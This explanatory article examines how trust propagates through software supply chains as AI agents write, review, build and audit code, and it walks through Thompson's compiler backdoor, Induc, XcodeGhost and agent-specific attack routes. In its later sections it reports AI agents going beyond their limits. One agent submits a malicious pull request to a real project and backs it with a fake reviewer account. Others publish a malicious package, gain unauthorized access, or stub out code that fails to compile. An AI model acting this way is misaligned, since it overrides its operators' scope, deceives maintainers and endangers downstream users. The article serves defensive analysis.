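# Trust propagation when AI agents sit inside software supply chains

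## Where do AI agents sit in the making of software, and what is being trusted?

A software supply chain is the sequence of people, programs and companies that takes a program from its first line of code to a user's computer. No user checks the whole chain, so someone who installs an app relies on its programmers, the strangers who wrote its ready-made components, the tools, such as compilers, that turned the code into a working program, and whoever runs the download server. If one of these is corrupt, the corruption passes to everyone further along the chain, often without a visible sign. In a classic 1984 demonstration, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can contain a backdoor, a hidden way past a security check, that isn't in the compiler's own source code.

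AI agents now do much of the work in software supply chains. They write and review code, choose components, run builds, and inspect finished products for the companies that use those products. Anyone who accepts an agent's work also relies, knowingly or not, on everything that shaped the agent, and passes that reliance on to the next user. This process is trust propagation, and its reach depends on which steps the agents perform and what people downstream check for themselves.

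### From source code to the user's machine

Source code is the text programmers write in a language such as C or Rust. They keep it in a repository, a shared store that records every change. To propose a change, a programmer opens a pull request, which is a bundle of edits. Somebody else reads the edits, a step called code review, and then either merges them into the repository or sends them back.

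A processor cannot run source code directly, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. The build is the whole process of gathering the inputs, running the compiler and assembling the result. The inputs include dependencies, which are packages that other people have published and that the program uses instead of repeating their work. A package is one or more files with a name and a version number that others can install, usually from a registry that matches names to files.

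The producer normally signs the package before publishing it. Signing starts with a hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The producer then uses a private key to compute a number from the hash, which is the digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not show that the file is safe, because a compromised build machine with access to the key can produce a valid signature for a malicious file.

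These steps make up the pipeline, which runs from written source through review, build and signing to the user's machine. Much of its standard vocabulary comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software against tampering. An artifact is anything a step produces, such as a source file, a review verdict or an executable. Provenance is a signed record of what produced an artifact, from which inputs and by which steps. SLSA's *Terminology* models the supply chain as a graph with no loops, whose arrows run from inputs to outputs. Each artifact inherits the supply chains of all its dependencies. Each dependency has its own source, build and distribution channel, so the full set of threats recurs at every level, according to SLSA's list of threats.

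SLSA starts the supply chain at source, defined as an artifact "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and traces provenance back no further. That is a sensible place to stop when a person wrote the text. On a strict reading, a change that one agent writes and another approves does not qualify as source. Even when a person gives the final approval, the record leaves out much of what determined the text, such as the model, its instructions and the web pages it retrieved. An earlier version of SLSA used approval from two authorized representatives to approximate the intent of the software's producer. Two agents running on the same model could formally satisfy such a rule.

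### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

Earlier AI coding tools suggested the next few lines while a person typed. Agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex work with far more autonomy. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) describes them as able to turn a task description into a complete pull request. An agent here is a language model together with the harness, instructions, tools and credentials that let it act, and these parts rarely all come from the same source.

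The weights are the many billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces from a given input. The model's developer supplies them. Most operators use the model over a network and never have a copy of the weights, and nobody can yet read weights the way an engineer reads source code.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. The model's developer or a separate company may supply it. Either way, the harness is itself a package with its own dependencies and build.

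An agent's instructions come from several sources. The harness vendor writes a system prompt, the operator's team adds rules files to the repository, and a developer gives the agent the day's task. The agent's memory consists of notes it saved in earlier sessions. The model receives all of this as text, in the same stream as the bug reports, documentation and code that the agent reads while working, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from other text.

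Tools are the actions the harness can carry out for the model, such as editing files, running commands or installing dependencies. Many come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. The operator supplies the credentials (passwords and keys) and tends to grant broad access. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs. An assistant on a developer's machine inherits those privileges, so a compromise there can spread to production systems.

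### Four roles, and how much of the work agents do

A writer produces source code and often chooses which dependencies to add. A reviewer reads a proposed change before it enters the repository and gives a verdict. A build or release operator turns merged source into a signed package, and handles little code but holds the most valuable keys. An auditor works for a recipient of the software and examines the finished product, sometimes with the source code and sometimes with only the executable.

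Agents have moved fastest into writing code. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). This is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.

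AI agents are also taking on code review, partly because there is more code to review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of work records from 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted coding agents. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI review sponsored the survey, so the number calls for some caution. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the intent of the code and not every detail. *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Anthropic's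 Claude Code team combines automated checks with AI review and asks for human approval according to risk.

The same vendor's AI can also write a code change and review it. Copilot, GitHub's assistant, carries out more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

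The most thoroughly described case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts how its 535,496 lines were moved from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. As many as 64 instances of Claude worked at once, in groups of four: one wrote, two reviewed, and one applied the corrections. Each reviewer saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. At the peak, Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner watched the outputs and fixed the process when it went wrong, but no one can read a million added lines in 11 days, so confidence in the result rested on the AI reviewers and on an existing test suite with about a million assertions. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so is not a neutral judge of how well the rewrite went.

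Bun also matters because Claude Code runs on it. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code executable and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which showed that it already used the rewritten Bun. Claude also writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's source, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). So earlier versions of a leading coding agent largely wrote its current harness. SLSA's graph still contains no loop, since every release is a new artifact, but today's Claude Code relies on the earlier Claudes that helped write it, much as a compiler relies on the older compilers that built it.

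### A worked example: the download library

A hypothetical open-source library downloads files over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol of the web, and thousands of programs use it to fetch their updates. Encryption alone would not protect these programs, because a program can have an encrypted connection to an impostor. So the server first presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a name, such as downloads.example.org, to a public key.

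The library must then check that the signatures on the certificate lead back to a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the tie between a name and a key, and whose key is on a list already stored on the user's machine. The certificate must also be in date and contain the name that the library asked for. The server must prove that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. If any check fails, the library must drop the connection. The stored list of authorities is the root of trust because the library accepts it without checking it, and every other check depends on it.

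Now suppose the library leaves out the one line that compares the names. Every download from an honest server still works, and every test that uses one still passes. But an attacker who controls the network in between can present a genuine certificate for another site that they own and deliver any file in place of the update. A subtler version skips the comparison for only one host name.

| Component | Works for | Takes in | Produces |
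|---|---|---|---|
| W, writing agent | the library's maintainer | tasks, the repository, documentation | pull requests, including new dependencies |
| R, reviewing agent | the library's maintainer | W's pull requests | approvals or objections |
| B, build service | the library's maintainer | merged source, compiler, dependencies | signed packages with provenance |
| A, auditing agent | a company that uses the library | the published package, its source and provenance | a report to the company |

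B is a machine with a compiler on it, plus an agent that starts the builds, repairs the settings when a build breaks and requests the signature. The company chose A but had no say over W, R or B. All the agents could be running on the same weights.

### Error and compromise

Agents make ordinary mistakes, as programmers do. Two minutes into Sumner's main run, instances of Claude that shared a working folder began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Later, when told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins are a borderline case, since they followed the instruction literally but defeated its purpose. They still count as ordinary error, because the agents explained their workarounds in long comments, and the problem disappeared within hours once Sumner told the reviewing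 instances to reject code that needed such comments.

A compromised agent is one whose output serves an aim its operator did not set. W could leave out the name comparison by accident or because it was compromised, and the code might be identical in both cases. Accidental bugs are not placed to avoid the tests, so a test that has caught most bugs of some kind will probably keep catching them. But an attacker who knows the tests puts the flaw where they do not reach. R's good record of catching W's accidental bugs is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch a planted backdoor.

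An attacker can compromise an agent through its weights, by slipping examples into the training data or tampering with the stored model. Every agent that runs on those weights then carries the fault, which in the example might mean W, R and A together. An attacker can also leave the weights intact and alter the harness, so that it rewrites prompts, replaces the model's output or copies out credentials. Comparing the hash of an installed harness with the one its vendor published detects tampering after publication, but not earlier tampering.

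An attacker can also plant text where the agent will read it, in a bug report, a web page or a tool's reply, without altering the agent's components. Gumbley and Ryan call this context poisoning and count MCP servers, rules files and dependencies among possible carriers. The planted text may affect only one session, but if the agent copies it into its memory or a rules file, later sessions start with it in their context.

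The remaining source needs no attacker. Training may leave a model with tendencies that its developer did not intend, and the agent may act on them, for instance by disabling a test it cannot pass and reporting success. Because every hash matches and no intruder appears in the logs, an investigator has only the agent's conduct as evidence.

### Trusting a component, verifying its output

We trust a component when we accept its output because of what produced it, and we verify an output when we accept it because it passed a check whose result does not depend on who made it. The two are easy to confuse in a pipeline full of agents. A maintainer who merges a change because R approved it is trusting R as well as W, not verifying the change. The added trust in R helps only to the extent that R does not share W's faults.

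SLSA relies on both trust and verification. Someone certifies the build platform, and users then trust it. SLSA defines the platform to include all the software, hardware, people and organizations that a faithful build depends on, so if an agent runs the build, the agent's weights, harness and instructions belong on the list. An automatic check also compares each package's provenance with the repository and build platform the producer said to expect. This check verifies only the package's origin, so the library with the missing comparison passes.

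To verify behaviour, A could point the library at a test server that holds a valid certificate for the wrong name and see whether the library refuses to connect. The result doesn't depend on W's honesty, but it covers only the case tried, so the test would miss the version that misbehaves for a single host name. If A runs the test and reports that it passed, the company is trusting A. If the company runs the test program itself, it relies on a checker, a small deterministic program that accepts or rejects an artifact without relying on whoever made it, and on the machine that runs the checker.

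## How can a compiler hide a backdoor that its source code does not show?

A checker, like any other program written in a compiled language, has to be compiled before it can run. Anyone who reads source code to learn what an executable will do assumes that the compiler translated it faithfully. In a trusting-trust attack, an attacker modifies a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself, then restores the compiler's original source code. The backdoor then exists only in executables, and each compiler executable passes it to the next.

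### The Air Force study of Multics

Working for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested the security of Multics, an operating system for large shared computers. They broke into the system and planted trap doors, an older name for backdoors. They changed the executable code but not the source, because a change to the executable does not appear in the listings that maintainers read. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report with a commentary.

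But recompiling the altered routine from clean source removes the trap door. Karger and Schell had put a trap door in one routine, learned that the next release would contain a recompiled version of that routine, and moved the trap door to a different one just before the release.

Karger and Schell also described a way around the problem, though they did not build it. Multics's developers had written most of its innermost code in the language PL/I, and the PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I. An attacker could alter the compiler to detect when it was compiling any of that innermost code and add a trap door. The same alteration could copy itself into each new version of the compiler. They guessed that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, still a trivial sum for a foreign agent.

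A security evaluation of Multics, reported in 1974, tested whether a vendor would ship tampered code. The evaluators planted a disarmed trap door in the development system at MIT; changing one instruction would have activated it. Honeywell, which sold Multics, then delivered the trap door to a computer at the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when a routine returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

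### Thompson's compiler, step by step

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, read about the idea in a source he could cite only as an "Unknown Air Force Document". He built a working version in the mid-1970s and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

The lecture starts with the puzzle of writing a program that prints its own source code. The usual solution stores the program's text as data and prints it twice, once as the data and once as the code that handles the data. Such a program can also contain and print any amount of other code.

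Next, Thompson showed that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler's source, also written in C, handles this with a line that amounts to "for `\n`, output `\n`". That line doesn't include the character's number, which the previous compiler executable supplies when it compiles the source.

Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The existing compiler rejects `\v`, so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, in the source, then compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. Thompson called this "learning", because every later compiler will still have the number even though it is no longer in the source.

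He then used the same route for a backdoor. The altered compiler works roughly like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add code that also accepts the attacker's password
    if source is the compiler:
        add both of these tests and the code they insert
    translate source into an executable
```

The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker adds the two tests to the compiler's source and compiles it with the clean compiler.
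2. The attacker installs the resulting executable as the official compiler.
3. The attacker deletes the two tests from the source.
4. Somebody later compiles the clean source. The installed compiler finds that it is compiling a compiler and puts both tests into the new executable.

The last step uses the self-printing program because the inserted code has to include a complete copy of itself, including the part that does the inserting. Otherwise, the backdoor would disappear after one generation.

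### Running the original code

Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. The programmer Russ Cox then asked for it and published it with notes in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), on his blog research!rsc. The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and the file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975.

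The code is simpler than the lecture might suggest, because it only compares each line of source text with a few fixed strings and does not analyse the program. When it finds `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line of the login program that encrypts the typed password, it adds instructions that accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. It identifies the compiler by three lines in a fixed order.

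Cox ran the backdoored compiler on an emulated copy of Unix from 1975. Compiling the compiler's original source produced an executable of 10,724 bytes with the clean compiler and 12,918 bytes with the backdoored one. Cox installed the backdoored version, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the password "codenih". He then added a similar backdoor to the current Go compiler. After he restored the source and rebuilt the compiler, it still altered a program that should have printed "hello, world".

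### What an inspector would see

Suppose an attacker has subverted the compiler that the build service B uses for the download library. The compiler detects the function that compares the names and makes the executable skip the comparison for one host. The writing agent W wrote the function correctly, and the reviewing agent R was right to approve it. B signs the package, and its provenance accurately lists the source and the compiler. The auditing agent A reads the source and finds the comparison in place. All of them may be honest and careful, but the library will still accept an impostor for that host. Rebuilding the compiler from its published source would not help if B used the subverted compiler to do it.

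Testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor either, because the attack acts only on very specific inputs, as Wheeler points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

The evidence is in the executable, so A could examine it with a disassembler, which turns machine instructions into a form that people can read. But a disassembler is also a compiled program. A subverted compiler could recognise the disassembler when compiling it and make it omit the backdoor from its output. The company would then need a disassembler from somewhere the attacker had not reached.

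It is less clear that Thompson went this far. Wheeler wrote that he did, as did Schneier (2006) in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*. Thompson does not mention it in the lecture, and the code Cox published targets only the login program and the compiler. That code does avoid one form of inspection, because it does nothing when a programmer asks the compiler to print the source text as it stands just before translation.

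Recollections from people who were at Bell Labs support this. Thompson let another group there, PWB, copy the compiler without telling them about the backdoor. In the mailing-list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, Thompson (2021) wrote that the group noticed the compiler grew by a byte each time they recompiled it, and they experimented until they broke the self-copying part. "The extra byte was my bug," he wrote. In the same thread, Linderman (2021) recalled that a colleague ran `nm`, a tool that lists the names used in an executable, and found a subroutine that was not in the source. If so, an ordinary tool that Thompson had not altered exposed the backdoor.

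It is unclear whether the group understood what they had found. Thompson doubted it, while McIlroy (2021) credited them with finding the Trojan horse without looking for it. These accounts all date from more than 45 years later. Wheeler stated in 2009 that nobody ever detected the attack. He later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which says the attack eventually failed but that he has no evidence anyone recognised it as an attack.

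### Four conditions, and how easily they fail

The attack needs a tool that processes its own next version, a trigger that recognises the target, a payload that does the damage, and persistence (the alteration survives a rebuild from clean source).

Compilers are the obvious tools of this kind, but Thompson also named assemblers, loaders and processor microcode, and a coding agent that edits its own harness could be another. A project can avoid depending on a compiler that compiles itself. The Go compiler is now written in Go, but Cox explains that its developers never require a version to compile itself. Each version builds from an earlier release, back to Go 1.4, which is written in C, and anyone can repeat the whole sequence. Doing so would remove a backdoor that exists only in a Go executable, although the sequence still depends on the C compiler that builds Go 1.4.

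Wheeler notes that the attack needs at least two triggers, one for a program worth attacking and one for the compiler. Either can stop matching when somebody edits the source. In Thompson's code, renaming the variable `pwbuf` would have produced a clean login program, and changing either of the first two lines that identify the compiler would have produced a clean compiler. Changing the third would have been worse for the attacker, because the code would have inserted a call to a subroutine without inserting the subroutine, and the build would probably have stopped with an error. The code doesn't work on the previous edition of Unix, because the part of the compiler that contained the backdoor processed only files beginning with `#`, and the compiler's own source file did not begin with one.

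Wheeler calls this weakness fragility and warns defenders not to count on it. An attacker can include many narrow triggers, so some still work after others have failed. A backdoor in the login program also gives the attacker a way back in to install new ones. When a trigger misfires, the result may look like an ordinary compiler bug, which programmers often work around without investigating.

### Induc and XcodeGhost

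In August 2009 a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, investigated an unexplained error that people were discussing on a forum for Delphi, a programming language and its development tools. Others had already noticed that a certain application modified their copy of Delphi every time it ran. Alekseev found a virus, which antivirus companies named Induc, and described it in an account published by EurekaLog (2009).

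When run, a program infected with the Induc virus looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the machine. If it found one, it copied the source of a standard library file called SysConst, added its own code and compiled the result. It then deleted the altered source, as Securelist's *Induc, the innovative file infector* explains. Every program the developer compiled afterwards contained the virus. Induc also stored its own source code as a list of strings, much as Thompson's code did. It kept the clean library file as SysConst.bak and altered the library only if that backup was missing, according to F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009).

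Induc had no payload apart from spreading. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* says antivirus companies missed it for about a year because it stole nothing and made no network connections, so their products had nothing to detect. By then it was in popular programs such as the AIMP media player and the QIP messaging client. It was even in Brazilian malware for stealing bank details, whose developers had evidently compiled it with infected copies of Delphi. Some security vendors had listed infected programs as safe. QIP checked its own integrity at startup, but its developers had computed the expected value from an infected build, so the program stopped working properly when someone removed the virus.

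XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, delivered its payload through modified copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. The installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and downloads from Apple could be slow in China, so some developers got it from a Chinese file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that every copy of versions 6.1 to 6.4 its researchers downloaded there contained an extra file. Xcode combined this file with the developer's code whenever it built an iPhone app.

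The infected apps sent the attacker details such as the device's name, country and network type. SecurityWeek reported that they could also display fake login pages and read the clipboard on command. According to Wheeler, at least two passed Apple's review and reached the App Store, and the security company FireEye later put the total at more than 4,000.

| Condition | Thompson's compiler | Induc | XcodeGhost |
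|---|---|---|---|
| Tool processes its own successor | Yes, the compiler compiles itself | Indirectly, as infected programs alter other copies of Delphi | No |
| Trigger | Exact lines in the login program and the compiler | A copy of Delphi 4 to 7 without SysConst.bak | None, since it affects every iPhone app built |
| Payload | A second password for every account | None | Data collection and remote commands |
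| Persistence | Survives a rebuild from clean source | The infected library file remains after its source is gone | Lasts only while the developer keeps the tampered copy |

Induc is closer to Thompson's attack than XcodeGhost is, because it reproduced without further help from its author. But it spread through compiled programs and never had to survive a rebuild of the Delphi compiler. XcodeGhost was a tampered download, and a developer could remove it from their machine by replacing it with Apple's version. The infected apps had clean source code in both cases, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the infection.

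The best candidate for a complete attack outside Bell Labs is known only from Mike Stute's memory of it, which Wheeler quotes. Stute recalled that a former graduate student had altered a compiler to reinfect itself when recompiled and to add a backdoor to the login program. Cox found the attack surprisingly short, so the rarity of such cases isn't evidence that it is difficult. Attackers have had little need for it because, as Cox observes, most people run executables that nobody has compared with any source code, and there are far easier ways to get malicious code into those.

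### Trust and verification

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He argued that no amount of checking the source would help, and the lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Taken literally, his conclusion rules out nearly all software, since almost nobody writes their own compiler, let alone the microcode beneath it.

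Wheeler replies that complaining about trust is a waste of time, because everyone in a modern society depends on other people for food and housing as well as software. He thinks the real problem was that users had no practical way to verify independently that an executable matched its source code. To let them do this, he proposes diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds a compiler using an unrelated one and compares the results.

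Wheeler's diagnosis fits Thompson's attack better than it fits XcodeGhost. Developers who downloaded the tampered Xcode already had a practical way to detect the tampering, because verifying Apple's signature revealed the extra files. Those who built infected apps either skipped this check or did not act on the result.

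## By what routes does a compromised agent affect software it never wrote?

A subverted compiler affects other programs only by translating them, but a compromised agent in a pipeline can affect them without editing their code. It can approve someone else's change, choose a package that a stranger maintains, use the key that signs a release, or leave a note for an agent that runs later. An investigator who searched only the agent's own changes would miss most of these effects.

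### The reliance graph

The effects can be traced on a graph of the pipeline in which every person, agent, tool and artifact is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that Y relies on X's output. In the download library, arrows run from the writing agent W to its changes, from those changes to the merged source, from the source to the packages that the build service B produces, and from each package to the programs that include it. An arrow also runs from the reviewing agent R to the merged source, because the maintainer relies partly on R's review when merging a change.

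A graph of build inputs alone would leave R out, since a compiler never reads a review. *AgentFlow* (2026), which describes how to extract dependency graphs from the source code of agent programs, similarly notes that a list of an agent's components does not show which tools the agent can call, what those tools can reach, or how its memory carries information elsewhere.

When a node is compromised, every node reachable from it along the arrows becomes suspect. A suspect artifact may still be sound, but one of the reasons for accepting it no longer holds. Suspicion stops at an arrow only if the recipient has verified the output without relying on the compromised node, and then only for the property the check covers.

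*DCI* (2026), a proposal for scoring how far open-source packages deserve trust, separates trust, which is a belief, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing trusted. A compromise makes a node less trustworthy at once, but people keep trusting its output fully until somebody notices. If nobody can say when the compromise began, all of the node's past output is suspect.

An agent may read a rules file that it wrote in an earlier session, so a fault can outlast the session that introduced it. This doesn't create a loop in the graph if each session counts as a separate node, as each release of Claude Code does. One arrow runs from Monday's session to the file, and another runs from the file to Tuesday's session.

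### Counting what becomes suspect

In a hypothetical year of work on the library, R approved 2,000 changes by others, including 300 by W, and B built 50 releases from the merged source.

| Compromised node | Suspect changes | Suspect releases | What someone would have to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | up to 50 | W's changes, and any code that depends on them |
| R | 2,000 | up to 50 | every change that entered on R's approval |
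| B | none | 50 | the packages, since the source is unaffected |

Each release contains whatever survives of all the earlier changes, so a flaw that W added before the first release could be in all 50. If W became compromised halfway through the year and the work was evenly spread, the figures would fall to 150 changes and 25 releases.

All three compromises can reach the same packages and users, even though R wrote nothing and B changed no source code. The counts measure how much must be checked after a compromise. They are a poor guide to the harm, because one bad change out of 300 is enough to cause it.

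### Code the agent writes

W's code runs inside every program that includes the library, with that program's permissions. A missing name comparison could expose a banking app whose developers have never heard of W. W can also affect other people's code inside the project, for example by editing a build script, which can change how the build machine handles files W never opened. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that agents now change build settings with limited human oversight. It lists checking such changes against fixed security rules before they take effect as an open problem.

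In July 2026 an agent tried to get malicious code into a real project without being asked to. It was taking part in a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

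In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a system in the challenge. This fits the definition of an agent compromised through its own conduct, because it was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set and nobody had given it the aim of infecting outside software.

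The maintainer refused the agent's change. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that, if merged, the change would have compromised anyone developing the project and, through the release process, anyone who later downloaded the installers. The agent did not need access to the build machine or the release keys, because the project's normal release process would have put the change into the installers.

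AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, deliberately left the internet open, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The misconfigured prompt is only part of the explanation, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

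The incident is good evidence that an agent can attempt a supply-chain attack of its own accord, but the 19 actions are poor evidence of how often one would in ordinary use, because most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The Hacker News also points out that AISI did not present the 17–2 split as a comparison between models.

### Review and audit verdicts

A false approval lets through flaws that other contributors wrote and an honest review might have caught. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 changes R reviewed, or 1%, contained a serious flaw. An honest R that catches three quarters of them stops 15 and lets five through. If R approves everything, all 20 enter the library.

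If a share *p* of *n* changes are flawed and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the flaws, then *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) flawed changes get through. If the reviewer stops catching anything, another *n* × *p* × *c* get through. The false approvals do no harm if no change is flawed or if the reviewer never caught anything. They do the most damage where the reviewer used to be good at catching flaws, which is also where the maintainer is most likely to have stopped reading the changes.

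This arithmetic treats flaws as accidents. An attacker who controlled R could have it keep rejecting ordinary bugs but approve one change that the attacker had submitted under another name. R's record would still look excellent, whereas approving everything would soon look odd. A compromised R could also block repairs. If someone noticed the missing name comparison and proposed restoring it, R could keep finding fault with the repair until the contributor gave up.

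An auditing agent can affect even more software. Its report covers a library and everything packaged with it, most of which comes from producers the agent's operator has never dealt with. If a company approves the library based on that report, every product it builds on the library relies on the agent. A second reviewer or auditor would restore less protection the more it shares the first one's faults.

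In the AISI incident, the agent forged a review. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent argued with him and altered the code. Then a second account, also created by the agent, posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the update separately and found it helpful. Anyone reading the thread would have seen two people supporting the change and one opposing it, but in the reliance graph both supporters lead back to a single node, the author of the code.

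The tactic nearly worked on Demir, who, according to SC Media, told Reuters that the replies had made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. Claude came from the same company as the model behind the attack, but the code's behavior when Demir ran it did not depend on either model's assessment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

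According to The Record, a smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning also appeared to refuse to continue at one point, producing text that declined to help with plans for social engineering. That refusal did not end the runs, which ended after AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. A correct verdict offers protection only if a later step has to wait for it.

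### Dependencies the agent chooses

When W adds a dependency, its pull request may contain one new line with a package name and version number. The package can hold thousands of lines of code and bring in other packages. R sees a plausible name but none of the code behind it. A compromised W could therefore deliver a backdoor without writing it, by choosing a package that the attacker controls.

Uncompromised agents also choose poor dependencies. *YUL* (2026), which presents a tool for blocking outdated dependencies, found that coding agents declared at least one in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% of runs with DeepSeek. The agents recalled version numbers from their training data, and newer releases had since appeared. An outdated version can contain known vulnerabilities that the newer release fixes, though not every outdated version is dangerous. If 40 of W's 300 changes added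 dependencies, about 12 would include an outdated one at the Opus rate. No attacker is involved at that point, but attackers do read the published lists of vulnerabilities.

A study from September 2026 shows how an attacker could exploit agents' reliance on documentation. Many companies publish llms.txt files, which present their documentation in a form that language models can easily read. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the study, in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. They found 8,265 of these files, including 120, each on a different site, that pointed to a package or domain name nobody had registered.

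The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted their server and recorded which programs had started the installation. Within an hour they had a response from inside a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, from other Fortune 500 companies and from startups. The records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

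About 2% of the scanned domains had a dangling name of this kind. The study gives no installation rate for agents, because nobody knows how many read the same files without installing anything. But one installation is enough to run a stranger's code on a company's machine. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes the problem from prompt injection, in which someone deliberately plants instructions for an agent. Here the documentation came from a real company and could have been harmless when it was written, but it becomes dangerous if an outsider later claims the name. Checking who wrote the document or whether anyone had tampered with it would reveal nothing wrong.

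People, like agents, follow recommendations without checking them. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, by the security company Koi, describes AI code editors that recommended extensions under unclaimed names. Koi claimed some of the names and published empty extensions whose descriptions plainly called them placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway. This weakness is not unique to agents, but agents can act on a recommendation at any hour without a person looking at the page.

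An agent can also publish bad packages itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Digital Health Insights reports that in one case, a model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Anyone who installs such a package relies on an agent, perhaps without knowing it.

### Build and release credentials

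A compromised agent B can alter a release without altering its source, as in the subverted compiler example. All 50 packages from that year then become suspect, even though their signatures are valid.

An attacker can do this kind of damage without controlling B by using stolen credentials. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, describes a recent example involving a coding agent's harness. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given an access key to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy stored traces, which are records of what coding agents did in past sessions.

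A small number of those traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into some of the outside software services that Cursor used internally, where the data included more credentials. On October 29, 2026, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache (a store of ready-to-download copies) behind Cursor's extension marketplace. At most 5,000 users may have received an altered version in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed them.

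Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, explains that the altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the developer's machine. Part of this failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights, but it still sent the attacker details about the machine. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything it had left behind. Some users may never have chosen to install it. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, said automatic updates could have delivered it, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

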